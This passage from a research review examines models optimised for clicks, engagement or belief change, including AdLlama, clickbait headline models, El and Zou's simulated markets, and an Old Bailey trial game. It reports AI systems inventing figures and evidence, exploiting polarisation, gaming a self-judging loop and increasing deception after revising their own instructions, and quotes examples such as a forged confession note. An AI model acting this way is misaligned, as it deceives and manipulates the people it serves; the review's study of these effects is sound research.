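A rough calculation shows how the second stage can increase total clicks. Suppose seven right-wing articles raise the user's chance of clicking on left-wing ones from 40% to 75%. Showing those seven instead of left-wing articles loses about 0.3 clicks each, or 2.1 in total. Each later left-wing article gains 0.35 clicks, so six of them make up the loss.

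The recommender did the reverse with right-wing users. It showed centrists, whose tastes it could not change, what they already liked. This contrast is good evidence that it had learned to exploit the polarising effect. Nobody had told it to polarise anyone, so the tactic was unrequested by this report's test, although it is a sequence of choices rather than a way of writing.

The result depends on the assumption that seeing the other side's articles makes people more partisan. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this assumption on research into real social media users but greatly simplified the findings. Their simulated users also never get bored or leave after a run of articles they dislike. If they did, the recommender would lose more engagement during the second stage.

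The strategy may not have gained much. A simple alternative, which recommended at random for ten turns and then kept recommending the source with the best click rate, earned similar rewards. The comparison is imperfect because the random turns also included some polarising articles. A recommender that always showed users their preferred source would have been a better baseline.

### Do feeds change people's attitudes?

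Carroll and colleagues noted in their 2022 simulation paper that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice. Milli and colleagues found that people felt slightly worse about their political opponents after reading tweets from the ranked feed, but they asked immediately after each tweet, so the result doesn't show whether the feeling lasted.

Longer experiments give reason to doubt that such effects last. Milli and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Guess and colleagues that tested how Facebook's and Instagram's ranking algorithms affected users. Between two weeks and three months after the experiment began, the study found no significant effect on hostility between political camps. It changed the feeds of only some users, so it cannot show what would happen if everyone's feed changed and people began writing different posts. Still, if ranking strongly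 changed how individual users felt about their political opponents, the study would probably have found an effect.

Later studies cited by Milli and colleagues also weaken the common suspicion that YouTube's recommendations led viewers step by step to extreme videos. In those studies, viewers often reached the videos through subscriptions or links from other sites.

These results count against the simulations more than against the Twitter audit. The simulated recommenders benefit only if users' tastes change, whereas an angry post can get a reply without changing anyone's mind. A generator could therefore learn to provoke readers even if their opinions stayed the same. However, hostility may not be necessary for engagement. Milli and colleagues cite an experiment by Piccardi and colleagues in which moving hostile posts lower in Twitter feeds did not reduce how often people liked and shared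 posts.

### Feeds that write their own content

Much of the recent work on "generative recommendation" still concerns selecting items rather than writing them. In *Uncertainty-aware Generative Recommendation* (2026), the model generates recommendations from a user's history, but they come from an existing set of items. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026) uses language models as simulated users, who choose one item from a list or none. A study of this kind can show whether recommendations become narrower, but not whether the writing becomes more flattering or less truthful.

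*Toward Holistic Evaluation of Recommender Systems Powered by Generative Models* (2025) discusses recommender systems that generate open-ended text. These systems can write personalised stories and explanations, but they can also recommend products that do not exist. The paper calls for checking their output against reliable sources. Such checks would catch fabrications but miss flattery or emotional pressure that contains no false claim.

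Published measurements of influence tactics in feeds that generate their own posts are hard to find. For now, the closest evidence comes from models that write individual adverts and headlines and learn from clicks.

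## Do advertising and headline models trained on clicks use more influence tactics?

Several companies have used real clicks to train or steer models that write adverts, headlines and emails, and people usually clicked more as a result. Few researchers have checked how the content changed. The clearest example of a particular style becoming more common comes from an academic project on headlines, not from an advertising system in use.

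### Meta's AdLlama

The largest published test took place on Facebook. Meta's Text Generation tool suggests other versions of an advert's text. Advertisers can select, edit or ignore the suggestions and can run up to five versions of the same advert. Meta's delivery system then shows the best-performing versions more often.

The first models behind this tool learned by imitation. Meta asked a larger language model, and later human contractors too, to rewrite existing adverts with instructions such as "make clear", "make actionable", "empathize" and "pose as a question". Meta then trained a small Llama 2 model to produce similar rewrites. AdLlama is an improved version of that model, trained further on clicks.

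The click data came from tests in which advertisers tried several of their own texts. These tests gave Jiang and colleagues about 7 million pairs differing only in text. Their reward model picked the winner in about 57% of pairs it had not seen, compared with 50% for guessing.

That is better than it sounds, because the labels are noisy. Suppose one text has a true click-through rate of 3.3% and the other 3.1%. If each gets 2,000 views, the minimum Meta required, the worse text will come out ahead by chance about 36% of the time, so even a perfect judge would agree with the label in only about 64% of such pairs. The labels would be more reliable for pairs with more views or a larger gap.

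Meta trained AdLlama against this reward model using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that changes the model in small steps. The objective included the KL and length penalties. To avoid training for too long, the team chose which version of AdLlama to keep by tracking the scores of a second reward model, trained on different data, and asking people to compare a small number of outputs.

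From 16 February to 25 April 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 US advertisers either AdLlama or the imitation model. The advertisers created about 640,000 ad variations in total.

| Measure | Imitation model | AdLlama | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click-through rate, adjusted for differences between advertisers | about 3.1% | about 3.3% | +6.7% |
| Click-through rate, unadjusted | 3.04% | 3.44% | +13% |
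| Ad variations per advertiser | 16.8 | 19.9 | +18.5% |

The adjusted figure comes from a regression on a logarithmic scale, with a coefficient of 0.0651 and a standard error of 0.0299. The coefficient's 95% confidence interval is therefore 0.0065 to 0.1237, which corresponds to a rise of between 0.7% and 13%. AdLlama probably increased clicks, but the true effect could be negligible or about twice the published figure.

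Some of the increase may come from the number of variations rather than better wording. Advertisers with AdLlama created more variations but no more adverts, so the delivery system had more versions of each advert to choose from. The experiment measured the effect of giving advertisers access to AdLlama, not the difference between the two models' text.

### What Meta did not count

Jiang and colleagues report clicks and advertisers' use of the tool, but not which tactics changed. In the paper and its supplement, they don't compare AdLlama's adverts with the imitation model's, or count how often either model used urgency, flattery or invented claims. So the extra clicks could have come from clearer offers, false deadlines or both.

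Finding a tactic in AdLlama's adverts would not show that click training caused it, because Meta had requested some tactics. The instruction "make actionable" encourages a call to action, and "empathize" encourages an emotional appeal. The imitation model learned from the same instructions, so it is a good comparison. If AdLlama used emotional appeals more often than the imitation model did on the same adverts, click training would be the likely cause.

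Advertisers' choices complicate this. A shop owner will often recognise and reject a false claim about their own product, which gives some protection against fabrication. That protection matters because Jiang and colleagues found more made-up details in the machine-written examples used to train the imitation model than in the human-written ones. The shop owner has less reason to reject a pushy deadline if it seems likely to sell.

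Meta trained on clicks rather than purchases because purchases are rarer and so give a noisier signal. The study therefore cannot show whether the extra clicks led to purchases that customers were happy with.

AdLlama learned from a single batch of past adverts, all written by people. Jiang and colleagues suggest that later versions could learn from the performance of the model's own adverts, which might help them discover new formats. That would also create the repeated rounds of training described earlier.

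### Earlier experiments with headlines and emails

Researchers had begun rewarding text generators for attention several years earlier. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Clickbait?*, trained a model to write sensational headlines for Chinese news. They first trained a scorer to distinguish heavily commented headlines on Tencent News from plain summaries written by another model, then rewarded the headline model for high scores. Human judges called 60.8% of the resulting headlines sensational.

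This sensationalism was the team's stated aim, but optimising the score also produced unintended garbled text. One headline about wearable devices ended, in translation, with "this message message pity introduction", yet scored 0.99996 out of 1.

Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours, used clicks to choose the subject lines of its notification emails. Each email featured one user's post, and the subject line had traditionally been the post's first few words. *Let AI Entertain You* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compares these openings with subject lines written by ChatGPT. For a post about a petition, ChatGPT wrote "Support backyard chickens in Papillion, NE!", which got only 56% as many clicks per email as the post's unfinished opening, "There is a petition in Papillion to try and get".

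The team then trained a reward model on about 50,000 comparisons and used it to choose between ChatGPT's line and the post's opening words. The table shows the effect on visits to Nextdoor, compared with always using the opening words.

| Method | Change in visits |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT writes the subject line | −6.5% |
| ChatGPT extracts a phrase from the post | −2.8% |
| ChatGPT extracts a phrase, and the reward model chooses between it and the opening words | +1% |

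Nextdoor users were often more likely to click on a neighbour's own words than on a polished slogan. When Zeng and colleagues trained a generator on the winning lines, 72% of the lines that the reward model scored highly were identical to the post's opening words. This is some evidence against the idea that optimising for clicks always makes text sound more like marketing. However, an opening that stops mid-sentence may attract clicks because it leaves readers curious, and Nextdoor did not test that explanation.

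The reward model sometimes gave higher scores to lines that used familiar tactics. It scored "My boyfriend decided to leave me took the only car" above "Good morning neighbors", and the original wording of a health alert above ChatGPT's summary, which Zeng and colleagues attribute to the urgency of the original. In both cases the material came from the user's post, because Nextdoor had instructed ChatGPT to extract the most interesting part without editing it. The reward model could therefore make emotional or urgent lines more common, but the system had little opportunity to invent them.

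Marketers have also trained models on A/B tests of emails. Jiang and colleagues cite *Causal Alignment* (2024), by Angelopoulos, Lee and Misra, among the smaller studies that found measurable benefits from language models, in this case for email marketing.

### Headline models that drifted into clickbait

The best evidence of an unrequested change comes from models trained on Upworthy's headline experiments, which Robertson and colleagues also used to study negative words. *LOLA* (Ye, Yoganarasimhan and Zheng, 2024) gives an example of what such a model would learn from. A plain headline about protecting New York's water supply got a click-through rate of 0.56%, while another for the same article, which presented Yoko Ono as the only thing standing between New York and "Catastrophic Gas Fracking", got 1.24%.

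*Why it Works* (Wang, Sudhir and Zhou, 2025) introduces a way to train on such experiments without learning only their surface patterns. In a talk on this approach, *Engaging Content, Not Clickbait*, Sudhir (2026) reported that ordinary training on winning and losing headlines made clickbait phrases 10 to 25 times more common. The models overused a few words and largely stopped using rare ones. *From What Works to Why It Works*, a seminar abstract with the same method and kind of data, reports that the share of generated headlines containing "shocking" rose from 0.7% to 43.7%.

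Under the formula for the KL penalty, this could happen even if readers did not strongly prefer the word. Going from 0.7% to 43.7% multiplies the odds of "shocking" by about 110. If the penalty's weight, β, were 0.1, headlines with the word would need to score only 0.47 points higher, which means winning 62% of comparisons. If β were 0.5, they would need to win 91%.

Random variation in the click data may have contributed. Sudhir's talk includes a pair of headlines about the death penalty, one of which ends with the teaser "But This?". The one with the teaser had a 38% higher click-through rate, but it got only 26 clicks from 2,974 views, compared with 19 from 3,017 for the other. If readers were equally likely to click either headline, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about 27% of the time. Training on pairs like this can reward a teaser that may have had no effect.

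It is also hard to predict from the wording which headline will win. Upworthy tested an average of 4.4 headlines per article, and the best language model that Ye and colleagues trained on the archive identified the winner only 47% of the time. When most differences between winning and losing headlines are this hard to learn, a model may rely heavily on the few words that seem to attract clicks across many stories.

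The increased use of "shocking" counts as an unrequested change because the training pairs were selected by clicks and nobody instructed the model to use the word. The word is not always an influence tactic, since some of Upworthy's stories may really have been shocking, but that is unlikely to explain a share of nearly 44%, especially as exaggerated language increased too.

In Wang, Sudhir and Zhou's remedy, a language model first suggests why one headline beat another. The system tests whether each explanation improves the headlines it generates across the training data, then searches for the best combination. Training uses these explanations alongside the clicks. An explanation may be that the winning headline leaves a gap in what readers know, focuses on a protagonist or adds details relevant to the audience.

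In the seminar abstract's comparison, human evaluators preferred headlines from this method 38% of the time and those from ordinary click training 31.5%. The method also reduced clickbait and exaggeration and preserved more of the vocabulary, whereas directly penalising clickbait did not improve every measure. However, the method does not remove influence tactics, and if its explanations mention curiosity gaps, the developers have now requested them.

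The evaluators' preference suggests that some of what the ordinary model learned about readers was wrong, although people may not click on the headlines they say they prefer. Testing both sets of headlines live would show whether the extra clickbait attracted readers or was mostly a training error.

### Choosing the tactics by hand

Another approach is to name the acceptable tactics in advance. Aperstein, Halifa and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait*, argue that clickbait takes ordinary journalistic devices too far. They describe an acceptable version and a clickbait version of each of ten devices.

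| Device | Acceptable version | Clickbait version |
|---|---|---|
| Information gap | Holds back a detail but gives the main fact | Hides an essential fact |
| Emphasis | Matches the importance of the event | Exaggerates it |
| Emotion | Highlights feelings the story justifies | Provokes fear, outrage or excitement beyond the facts |
| Focus | Leads with the most newsworthy point | Leads with a dramatic side issue |
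| Lists and comparisons | Organises information | Uses superlatives to make things seem exceptional |
| Vague references | Leaves something unnamed until the article | Obscures the meaning to make readers curious |
| Addressing the reader | Hints at why the story matters to them | Urges them to click |
| Storytelling | Signals that there is more to read | Leaves out the outcome |
| Unexpected connections | Makes a surprising but factual link | Forces a misleading link |
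| Questions | Raises a real uncertainty | Assumes something false or exaggerates the stakes |

To build training data, the team had a language model rewrite neutral Reuters headlines as clickbait, using up to three of these devices per headline. They trained one classifier to recognise the devices and another to recognise clickbait. While a language model writes a headline, the first classifier makes words that fit the chosen device more likely, and the second makes words that resemble clickbait less likely.

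The published examples are mixed. Without the clickbait control, a headline about Apple and encryption read "What is Behind the Apple Case: A Deepening Divide on Encryption Policy". With the control, it began with "Behind Closed Doors" and ended with "Encryption Secrets", which sounds more sensational. The control also turned a neutral report that Lockheed Martin had won a $450 million contract into "Lockheed Martin Lands Lucrative Pentagon Deal: But at What Cost to Taxpayers?" The original headline raised no concern about taxpayers.

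Aperstein and colleagues used no click data and did not test the headlines on readers, so their method shows how developers can specify tactics but not whether the acceptable versions attract as many clicks as the clickbait ones. *Generative Policy Improvement from Observational Data* (2026) also specifies tactics by hand. Its headline generator receives one of four strategies (summary, curiosity, emotion or direct address) and an instruction not to invent facts. Labelling each headline with its strategy makes it easy to see when a system starts using emotion or curiosity more often, but the labels would not reveal a tactic missing from the list, such as an invented deadline.

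### Image adverts trained on clicks

Training on clicks can also change pictures. *CTR-Driven Advertising Image Generation with Multimodal Large Language Models* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at the Chinese online retailer JD.com that creates backgrounds for product photos. One model writes a description of a background, and an image generator draws it around the product. The first model was trained using feedback from a reward model, which picked the more-clicked image in 58.6% of test pairs.

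The team worried that the system would learn backgrounds that got clicks but did not suit the product. A sporty scene might help sell running shoes, for example, and then turn up behind a bottle of face cream. Advertising professionals checked images of 1,000 products. Before click training, 15.8% had a background that did not match the product. After five passes through the data with the ordinary method, the share was 40.3%.

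Chen and colleagues then added a training step that taught the model to prefer a description paired with the right product over the same description paired with an altered or mismatched product. This limited the share of mismatches to 20.2%. In a one-week online test, the modified system raised the click-through rate by 7.4% over the model before click training, compared with 5.7% for the ordinary method, so keeping backgrounds relevant did not reduce clicks overall. But staff had removed mismatched images before the test, so it did not measure how shoppers would have reacted to them.

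A mismatched background is an unrequested change, but not necessarily an influence tactic. It could just look odd, or it could mislead by suggesting that a product has a use or quality it lacks. The professionals judged style, colour and context, not whether the images created false impressions.

A newer JD.com system edits existing adverts. In *Evolving Creatives with Clicks*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a vision model to label 51 features in more than 550,000 advert images, including the layout, the text and how the product appeared. They selected 28 that were linked to clicks. Another model then compared high- and low-performing images of the same product and suggested edits. These edits became the first training examples.

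In the second stage, Zhang and colleagues published edited adverts and trained on shoppers' real clicks instead of a reward model's predictions, which avoids some of the reward model's mistakes about what people click. In a test with about 20 million views, the final system raised the click-through rate by 6.86% over the original images. The team describes the edited images as having cleaner layouts, more suitable backgrounds, clearer product presentation and more focused text.

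If those descriptions are typical, much of the gain came from making adverts easier to understand. But the descriptions come from selected examples, and professionals had reviewed every image before publication. The developers had also directed the model towards features linked to clicks, so some of the changes were requested. Neither JD.com study measures changes in faces, emotional expressions or exaggerated claims in its main results. Zhang and colleagues' labels could be used to count some of these changes, because they cover the promotional text and the people shown in adverts.

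### The missing tactic audit

The live tests at Meta and JD.com are good evidence that training on clicks can make generated adverts attract more clicks. In the headline experiments, it also made one style of writing about 60 times more common. Few before-and-after counts of deployed advertising models' tactics have been published, so it remains unknown whether these models now use more false urgency, flattery or invented claims.

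Meta could audit AdLlama for influence tactics by giving it and the imitation model the same adverts to rewrite. It would need to count the tactics in the suggestions, in the versions advertisers selected and in the versions Facebook users saw. More tactics in AdLlama's suggestions would point to click training. If the suggestions were similar but the selected versions differed, advertisers' choices would be the more likely cause. A difference that appeared only in what users saw would point to the delivery system.

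Meta would need about 8,000 adverts from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in false urgency from 5% to 6% of adverts. Its 2024 experiment included 640,000 variations, far more than this test would require.

Checking whether the claims are true would take more work. Auditors could flag any claim in a rewrite that the original advert does not support, such as a deadline or limited stock. That would identify fabrications, but only the advertiser's records could show which had misled customers.

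## What happens when models compete for simulated buyers, voters and readers?

El and Zou used language models as the audience and counted misleading or inflammatory messages before and after training, a comparison the advertising studies lack. Their models generally wrote more of these messages after training on the choices of simulated customers, voters and social media users. The evidence is strongest for a rise in invented numbers in one model's social media posts and a smaller, more consistent rise in populist language in campaign speeches.

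### How the contests worked

El and Zou used two open models with 8 billion parameters each, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon electronics listings, campaign speeches from the biographies of US congressional candidates, and social media posts from CNN and Daily Mail articles. El and Zou instructed them to stay faithful to the source. Each task had 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing.

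OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini simulated the audience using 20 personas, including film characters such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and the embittered actor from *Galaxy Quest*. Each persona read two messages, wrote down its thoughts, and chose which product to buy, which candidate to support or which post to like.

In "rejection fine-tuning", the model learned to reproduce whichever of its two messages most personas preferred, along with the reasoning that led to it. In "text feedback", it also learned to predict each persona's comments on the two messages. Unlike a vote, a comment can show which part of a pitch appealed to a buyer.

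El and Zou took the name "Moloch's Bargain" from Scott Alexander's 2014 essay "Meditations on Moloch", which describes races to the bottom. Their experiment creates pressure to win but doesn't reproduce such a race, because both training messages came from the same model and no rival adapted in response. In a real market, rival sellers could push each other further or expose each other's false claims.

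### What changed in the messages

For the Garmin watch case, rejection fine-tuning produced a vague claim about "high-quality materials", while text feedback produced the invented claim about silicone. In the election example, the untrained model called a candidate a "powerful defender of our Constitution". After either kind of training, it instead attacked "the radical progressive left's assault on our Constitution".

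The social media example concerns a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, that killed at least 78 people. The untrained model's post gave no death toll. After rejection fine-tuning, the post correctly included a toll of at least 78, but after text feedback it put the toll at 80.

These posts suggest that some of the errors may arise because simulated readers like specific figures. Training would then lead the model to include more figures, and some would be wrong even if the model were no more likely to get each one wrong. Comparing the share of figures that are invented before and after training would test this.

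El and Zou used GPT-4o to label the test messages. The table gives the percentage it flagged, with the relative change from the untrained model in brackets.

| Label | Model | Before training | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% (+57%) | 1.27% (+40%) |
| | Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% (+6%) | 2.60% (+14%) |
| Elections: populism | Qwen | 26.69% | 30.01% (+12%) | 29.87% (+12%) |
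| | Llama | 23.02% | 24.45% (+6%) | 24.97% (+8%) |
| Elections: disinformation | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% (+22%) | 7.23% (+27%) |
| | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% (+26%) | 6.41% (+26%) |
| Social media: unsafe encouragement | Qwen | 1.60% | 1.69% (+6%) | 1.86% (+16%) |
| | Llama | 0.98% | 1.24% (+27%) | 1.37% (+40%) |
| Social media: disinformation | Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% (+139%) | 4.79% (+189%) |
| | Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% (−15%) | 5.53% (−29%) |

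"Disinformation" here means any number or quantitative claim that does not appear in the source. It would include a correct figure that the model drew from elsewhere, but not an invented quotation. The populism label covers charged phrases such as "take back" and "the system is broken". For sales, GPT-4o checked whether messages promoted or excused unfair or deceptive practices, a test based on US consumer protection law.

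### What the headline percentages mean

El and Zou report in their abstract that a "6.3% increase in sales" came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. The simulated buyers had to choose one of two pitches, so total sales could not rise. The 6.3% is an excess win rate. The trained model won 56.3% of the paired choices against the untrained one, 6.3 percentage points more than half.

The two figures also come from different training runs. Llama's 6.3-point gain followed rejection fine-tuning, which raised misrepresentation by 5.7%. The 14.0% rise in misrepresentation followed text feedback and amounts to about three extra messages out of 1,024.

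The election figures in the abstract come from different models. Llama gained 4.9 points of vote share, but the 22.3% rise in disinformation and the 12.5% rise in populism are from Qwen, which gained only 2.4 points in that run. The social media figures both come from Qwen, which won 57.5% of contests with text feedback while its disinformation rate rose by 188.6%. The El and Zou abstract for ICML 2026, a leading machine learning conference, repeats all these headline figures.

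### How strong is the evidence?

If each test item produced one message, the number of Qwen's sales messages containing misrepresentation rose from about 9 to 15 after rejection fine-tuning. A difference at least that large would occur by chance about 31% of the time. The number of its social media messages containing disinformation rose from about 17 to 49 after text feedback, which would occur by chance less than 0.1% of the time.

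El and Zou report a standard deviation for each rate, calculated by having GPT-4o label the same messages three times. It does not show how much the rate would vary if the model wrote new messages or the team repeated the training. For example, GPT-4o flagged 10 of the untrained Llama's posts for unsafe encouragement every time, so the reported spread is zero, but a fresh set of 1,024 posts could easily have contained 7 or 13 flagged posts.

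A second set of experiments gives a better idea of how much the results vary by chance. El and Zou replaced the personas with short demographic profiles, choosing each person's age, sex, education, income and urban or rural home at random. The untrained models had no information about either audience, so their results should have been similar in both sets. But untrained Qwen's disinformation rate on social media was 1.66% in the first set and 2.70% in the second, which is 63% higher. Untrained Llama's was 7.78% in the first and 5.86% in the second, so its apparent improvement after training may also have been chance.

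With the demographic audience, text feedback raised Qwen's social media disinformation from 2.70% to 4.79%. That is an increase of 77% rather than 189%, but chance alone would still produce a gap this large only about 2% of the time. Rejection fine-tuning reduced the rate to 2.38%. Averaged over both models and training methods, election disinformation did not change and unsafe encouragement fell by 6%.

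Populist language increased in all eight comparisons across the two audiences, by between 6% and 25%. This consistency is better evidence than any single increase. The untrained models already used populist language in more than a fifth of speeches, so even a 6% rise means about 15 more speeches.

It is less clear that the audience's choices caused Qwen's large increase in invented numbers. If 1.66% of drafts contain an invented number and always beat drafts without one, about 3.3% of the winners will contain one when each choice is between two drafts. A model that copied the winners exactly could therefore roughly double its rate at most, but Qwen's rate nearly tripled with text feedback.

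The extra increase might come from learning the personas' comments, from a side effect of fine-tuning, or from chance. Training another copy of the model on randomly chosen drafts would help separate these explanations, but El and Zou compared the trained models only with each other and with the untrained model.

They also checked GPT-4o's labels against human judgements on 20 messages for each label. The two agreed on 18 of the 20 for every label except unsafe encouragement, where they agreed on 16. But each check included only ten messages that people considered acceptable, which is too few to detect a false-alarm rate of 1% or 2%, and several of the rates in the table are that low.

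No independent team appears to have published a replication. The closest support comes from Wei and colleagues, who also saw misaligned behaviour emerge when they rewarded a model only for persuasion. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), which is less directly comparable, found no statistically clear change in deception after 50 steps of reinforcement learning, but cautions that its training was limited and that other methods could still increase deception.

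### Do simulated audiences behave like people?

El and Zou tested one of their trained models on 38 real people. They showed participants pairs of sales pitches for 49 products. In each pair, the untrained Llama wrote one pitch and the version trained with text feedback wrote the other. Participants chose the trained model's pitch as the one more likely to make them buy in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%). The simulated audience had preferred the trained model's pitches 55.9% of the time.

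The match is encouraging, although El and Zou's significance test treats all 925 choices as independent. About 19 people judged each pair, and they may often have agreed on which pitch was better. If choices on the same pair had a correlation of 0.2, the p-value would rise from 0.0002 to about 0.08, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

Participants also had no product description to check the pitches against. The test therefore shows that the trained pitches may appeal to people, but not whether people would accept an invented fact if they could check it. El and Zou acknowledge that real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalise fabrication, which might reduce the misalignment.

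*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators of customer service users with 451 people who each dealt with the same AI agent. The simulated customers were too cooperative. When the agent made a mistake, they tended to change course quietly, whereas people were more likely to object. On a 100-point index of similarity to people, GPT-4o-mini scored 72.1 and the best simulator 76.0, compared with 92.7 for people measured against one another.

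A simulated audience that rarely objects could make fabrication seem more rewarding than it is. Excessive politeness matters less in El and Zou's contests than it would in ratings, because the simulator has to choose between two messages even if it would rate both highly. It matters more whether the simulator chooses for the same reasons as people.

Simulated readers may also understate the appeal of false posts. Choi, Young and Ferrara (*Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks*, 2026) gave language models the profiles of people who had answered surveys about false claims on health, climate and politics. The models' answers correlated modestly with the people's, but the models exaggerated the link between believing a claim and being willing to share it. People also share things to entertain others or express an identity. The paper cites a study in which people shared 16% of headlines despite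 judging them inaccurate. A simulated audience that shares mainly what it believes would give too little engagement to posts that people share without believing.

Using a more capable model as the audience may not solve this, because Zhou and colleagues found that general ability did not reliably make simulators more realistic. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) found large differences between real users and 24 simulators in coding and writing tasks, so the gap extends beyond customer service.

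This makes the direction of the bias in El and Zou's results uncertain. A simulated audience is useful for finding tactics that a model might learn, but the rates at which they appear should not be used as forecasts for real markets. An exception would be a market where AI assistants do the shopping because, as El and Zou point out, the simulated buyers would then be much closer to the real ones.

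### The same pressure without training

A model can also adapt to feedback without any change to its weights, the stored numbers that training adjusts. Suppose a program asks a model to write a post, records the engagement, then adds the post and its score to the prompt and asks for a better version. If a sharper post scored well, the next version may be sharper still, because the prompt now contains evidence that sharpness works. Deleting that history removes the adaptation, whereas a trained model keeps what it has learned.

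In a 2024 experiment, Alexander Pan and colleagues used a feedback loop to revise tweets for greater engagement from simulated readers, and the tweets became more toxic. The result also depends on the simulated readers, because AI audiences do not always reward toxicity. On a social network made up of language models, *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (2026) found that toxic accounts got more engagement overall, but 80% of them got slightly more on their non-toxic posts than on their toxic ones.

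*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) examines how this kind of loop goes wrong. One model acted as both author and judge of college application essays, revising each essay five times. With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose well above those of human experts, who thought the essays had got worse. The gap was smaller with GPT-4.

For GPT-3.5, the gap between the judge's scores and the experts' was no longer statistically significant when the author and judge saw different numbers of earlier drafts. A judge that saw only the current essay also scored close to the experts. Showing a simulated audience each new message without its earlier versions might therefore prevent some of this drift, although the experiment used a writing rubric rather than likes or sales.

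When companies let a model rewrite its own instructions, the effects of a feedback loop can last. Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Deception*, tested this with AI agents that competed for contracts in 50 scenarios. GPT-4o played the client and could not see the bidders' true abilities. After one session, each agent reviewed it and revised its own instructions. In the version that neither allowed nor encouraged deception, GPT-5's win rate rose from 6% to 48%, and the share of its turns that contained deception rose from 64% to 78%. That share rose for all six models.

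All the models had already lied in at least 84% of sessions before revising anything, so the loop mainly strengthened an existing behaviour. The higher win rates may also come partly from better arguments, since the revisions could change more than the lies. Guiding the agents towards honesty did not fully solve the problem. With this guidance, Gemini won every contract and used deception in a smaller share of its turns, but it made more distinct false claims per session than after unguided revision. Developers can read the new instructions that this kind of loop produces and look for deceptive strategies before the agent uses them again.

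## What do models learn when rewarded for changing someone's mind?

El and Zou trained models to write messages that would be chosen over an alternative. Wei and colleagues instead used simulated criminal trials and rewarded models for how far they moved a listener's belief. The models became much more convincing, but they also invented several times as much evidence. Research with real people has also found a loss of accuracy, though a far smaller one.

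### Why reward belief change?

A conversion, the outcome sellers want, is a poor training signal because it comes only at the end of a conversation and gives little information about which message worked. A listener's beliefs can change after every message, so recording them gives developers more to train on. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested this with a simulated listener in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*. A model rewarded partly for each change in the listener's beliefs won full agreement in 52.5% of conversations, compared with 35.8% for the best version rewarded only for the final outcome.

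Belief change is also a plausible stand-in for conversion. A juror who becomes surer of guilt is more likely to convict, and a shopper who becomes surer that a product is good is more likely to buy it. Conversation can change what people choose. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), shoppers picked sponsored products 55.5% of the time after a chatbot promoted them, even when the products carried a "Sponsored" label. Random choice would have given about 20%.

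Rewarding a model for changing attitudes can favour different tactics from rewarding it for getting people to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AI models ask 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions. In the second of two studies, a conversation with the AI raised the signing rate by 19.7 percentage points. But the approaches that most improved people's opinion of a petition did not win the most signatures. Giving information about the issue was among the best ways to change attitudes but the worst of eight ways to get people to sign.

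A model rewarded for signatures might therefore learn to ask for small commitments first, while one rewarded for changing attitudes might learn to supply facts. The evidence for this is limited, because all the strategies worked and the gaps between them were modest. With only eight strategies, the true correlation between their effects on signatures and on attitudes could also be quite different from the one in the sample.

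Either signal rewards persuasion by any method, so a model earns as much for a forged confession as for a sound argument if both change the listener's mind equally.

### The Old Bailey game

The trials come from the records of London's central criminal court between 1674 and 1913. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) split the transcripts into pieces of evidence. Wei and colleagues used 1,121 of these cases for training and another 100 for testing.

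The model in training plays the prosecutor and sees the evidence. Another language model plays the juror, who knows the charge but not the evidence. In each of three turns, the prosecutor makes an argument of about 500 words, and the juror replies with reasons and a probability that the defendant is guilty. The reward is:

reward = μ₃ − μ₀ + 0.1 · format score

Here μ₀ is the probability of guilt the juror assigns at the start, and μ₃ is the probability after the third turn. The format score only rewards the model for laying out its answer correctly. A "neutral" juror starts at 0.5, while a "stubborn" juror starts at 0.1 and has instructions to demand overwhelming proof.

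The prosecutor has instructions to be honest. The juror is told that the prosecutor may withhold evidence, but that any evidence the prosecutor reveals is true. Because there is also no defence lawyer, the prosecutor can invent facts with almost no risk of exposure, much as the chatbot could in the shopping experiment, where only it could see the product features.

Wei and colleagues trained two small Qwen3 models, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, for 100 steps. The training algorithm, GRPO, compares several attempts at the same case and makes the better-scoring ones more likely. The KL penalty was light, with β = 0.01. Under the idealised formula from earlier, adding just 0.1 to the juror's belief would multiply a tactic's odds by exp(0.1/0.01), or about 22,000. A hundred steps of real training produce a far smaller change, but the penalty would have done little to limit any tactic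 that worked.

### More convincing, with more invented evidence

With the stubborn juror, the average belief shift rose from 0.49 to 0.86 for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the larger one. The juror started at 0.1, so the largest possible shift was 0.9, and both models left the juror about 96% sure of guilt on average.

The models invented about one claim per game before training and more than six afterwards. The number of different misaligned tactics per game rose by only about 25%, partly because this measure counts false information as one tactic however many facts the model makes up. Misrepresentation of real evidence and "belief coercion", which includes telling the juror what probability to hold, also increased sharply.

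One case shows how the juror's replies could steer what the model invented. Two men were accused of stealing a sailor's bag of clothes, which a constable had found under a bed. In the first turn, the trained 4-billion-parameter model relied mostly on the real evidence, and the juror's belief rose to 0.45. The juror explained that the case lacked an eyewitness or a confession. The model then invented a note in one defendant's handwriting: "I took the clothes. Put them under the bed. Don't tell." It also described surveillance video from a pub, although the court records end in 1913.

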